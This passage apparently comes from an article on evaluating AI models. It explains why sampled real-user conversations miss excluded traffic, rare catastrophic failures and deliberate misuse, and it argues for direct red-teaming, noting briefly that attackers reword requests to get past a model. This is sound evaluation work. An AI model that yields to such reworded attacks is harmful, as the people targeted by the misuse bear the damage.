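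Samples of real use also exclude some traffic. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, developers using the API, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, temporary chats, and conversations with attached files, so their estimates apply best to the remaining traffic. The mix of requests may also change after a release, especially if the new model can do things the old one could not.

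Very rare failures are likely to be missing as well. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this with weights, as with any other stratum. Evaluators would still need some idea of which conversations are risky.

Deliberate misuse is even harder to measure this way. Someone planning serious harm may prefer the API or a temporary chat, which the sample leaves out. The attacks in the old conversations were also aimed at the old model, and attackers will change their methods once they see how the new one responds. An average over real use also counts every conversation equally, although one successful attack may do more damage than thousands of minor failures. For this risk, the evaluator still needs people to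 attack the new model directly. A 30% failure rate on reworded requests is more informative here than a population failure rate of 0.3%, because an attacker can send only reworded requests.
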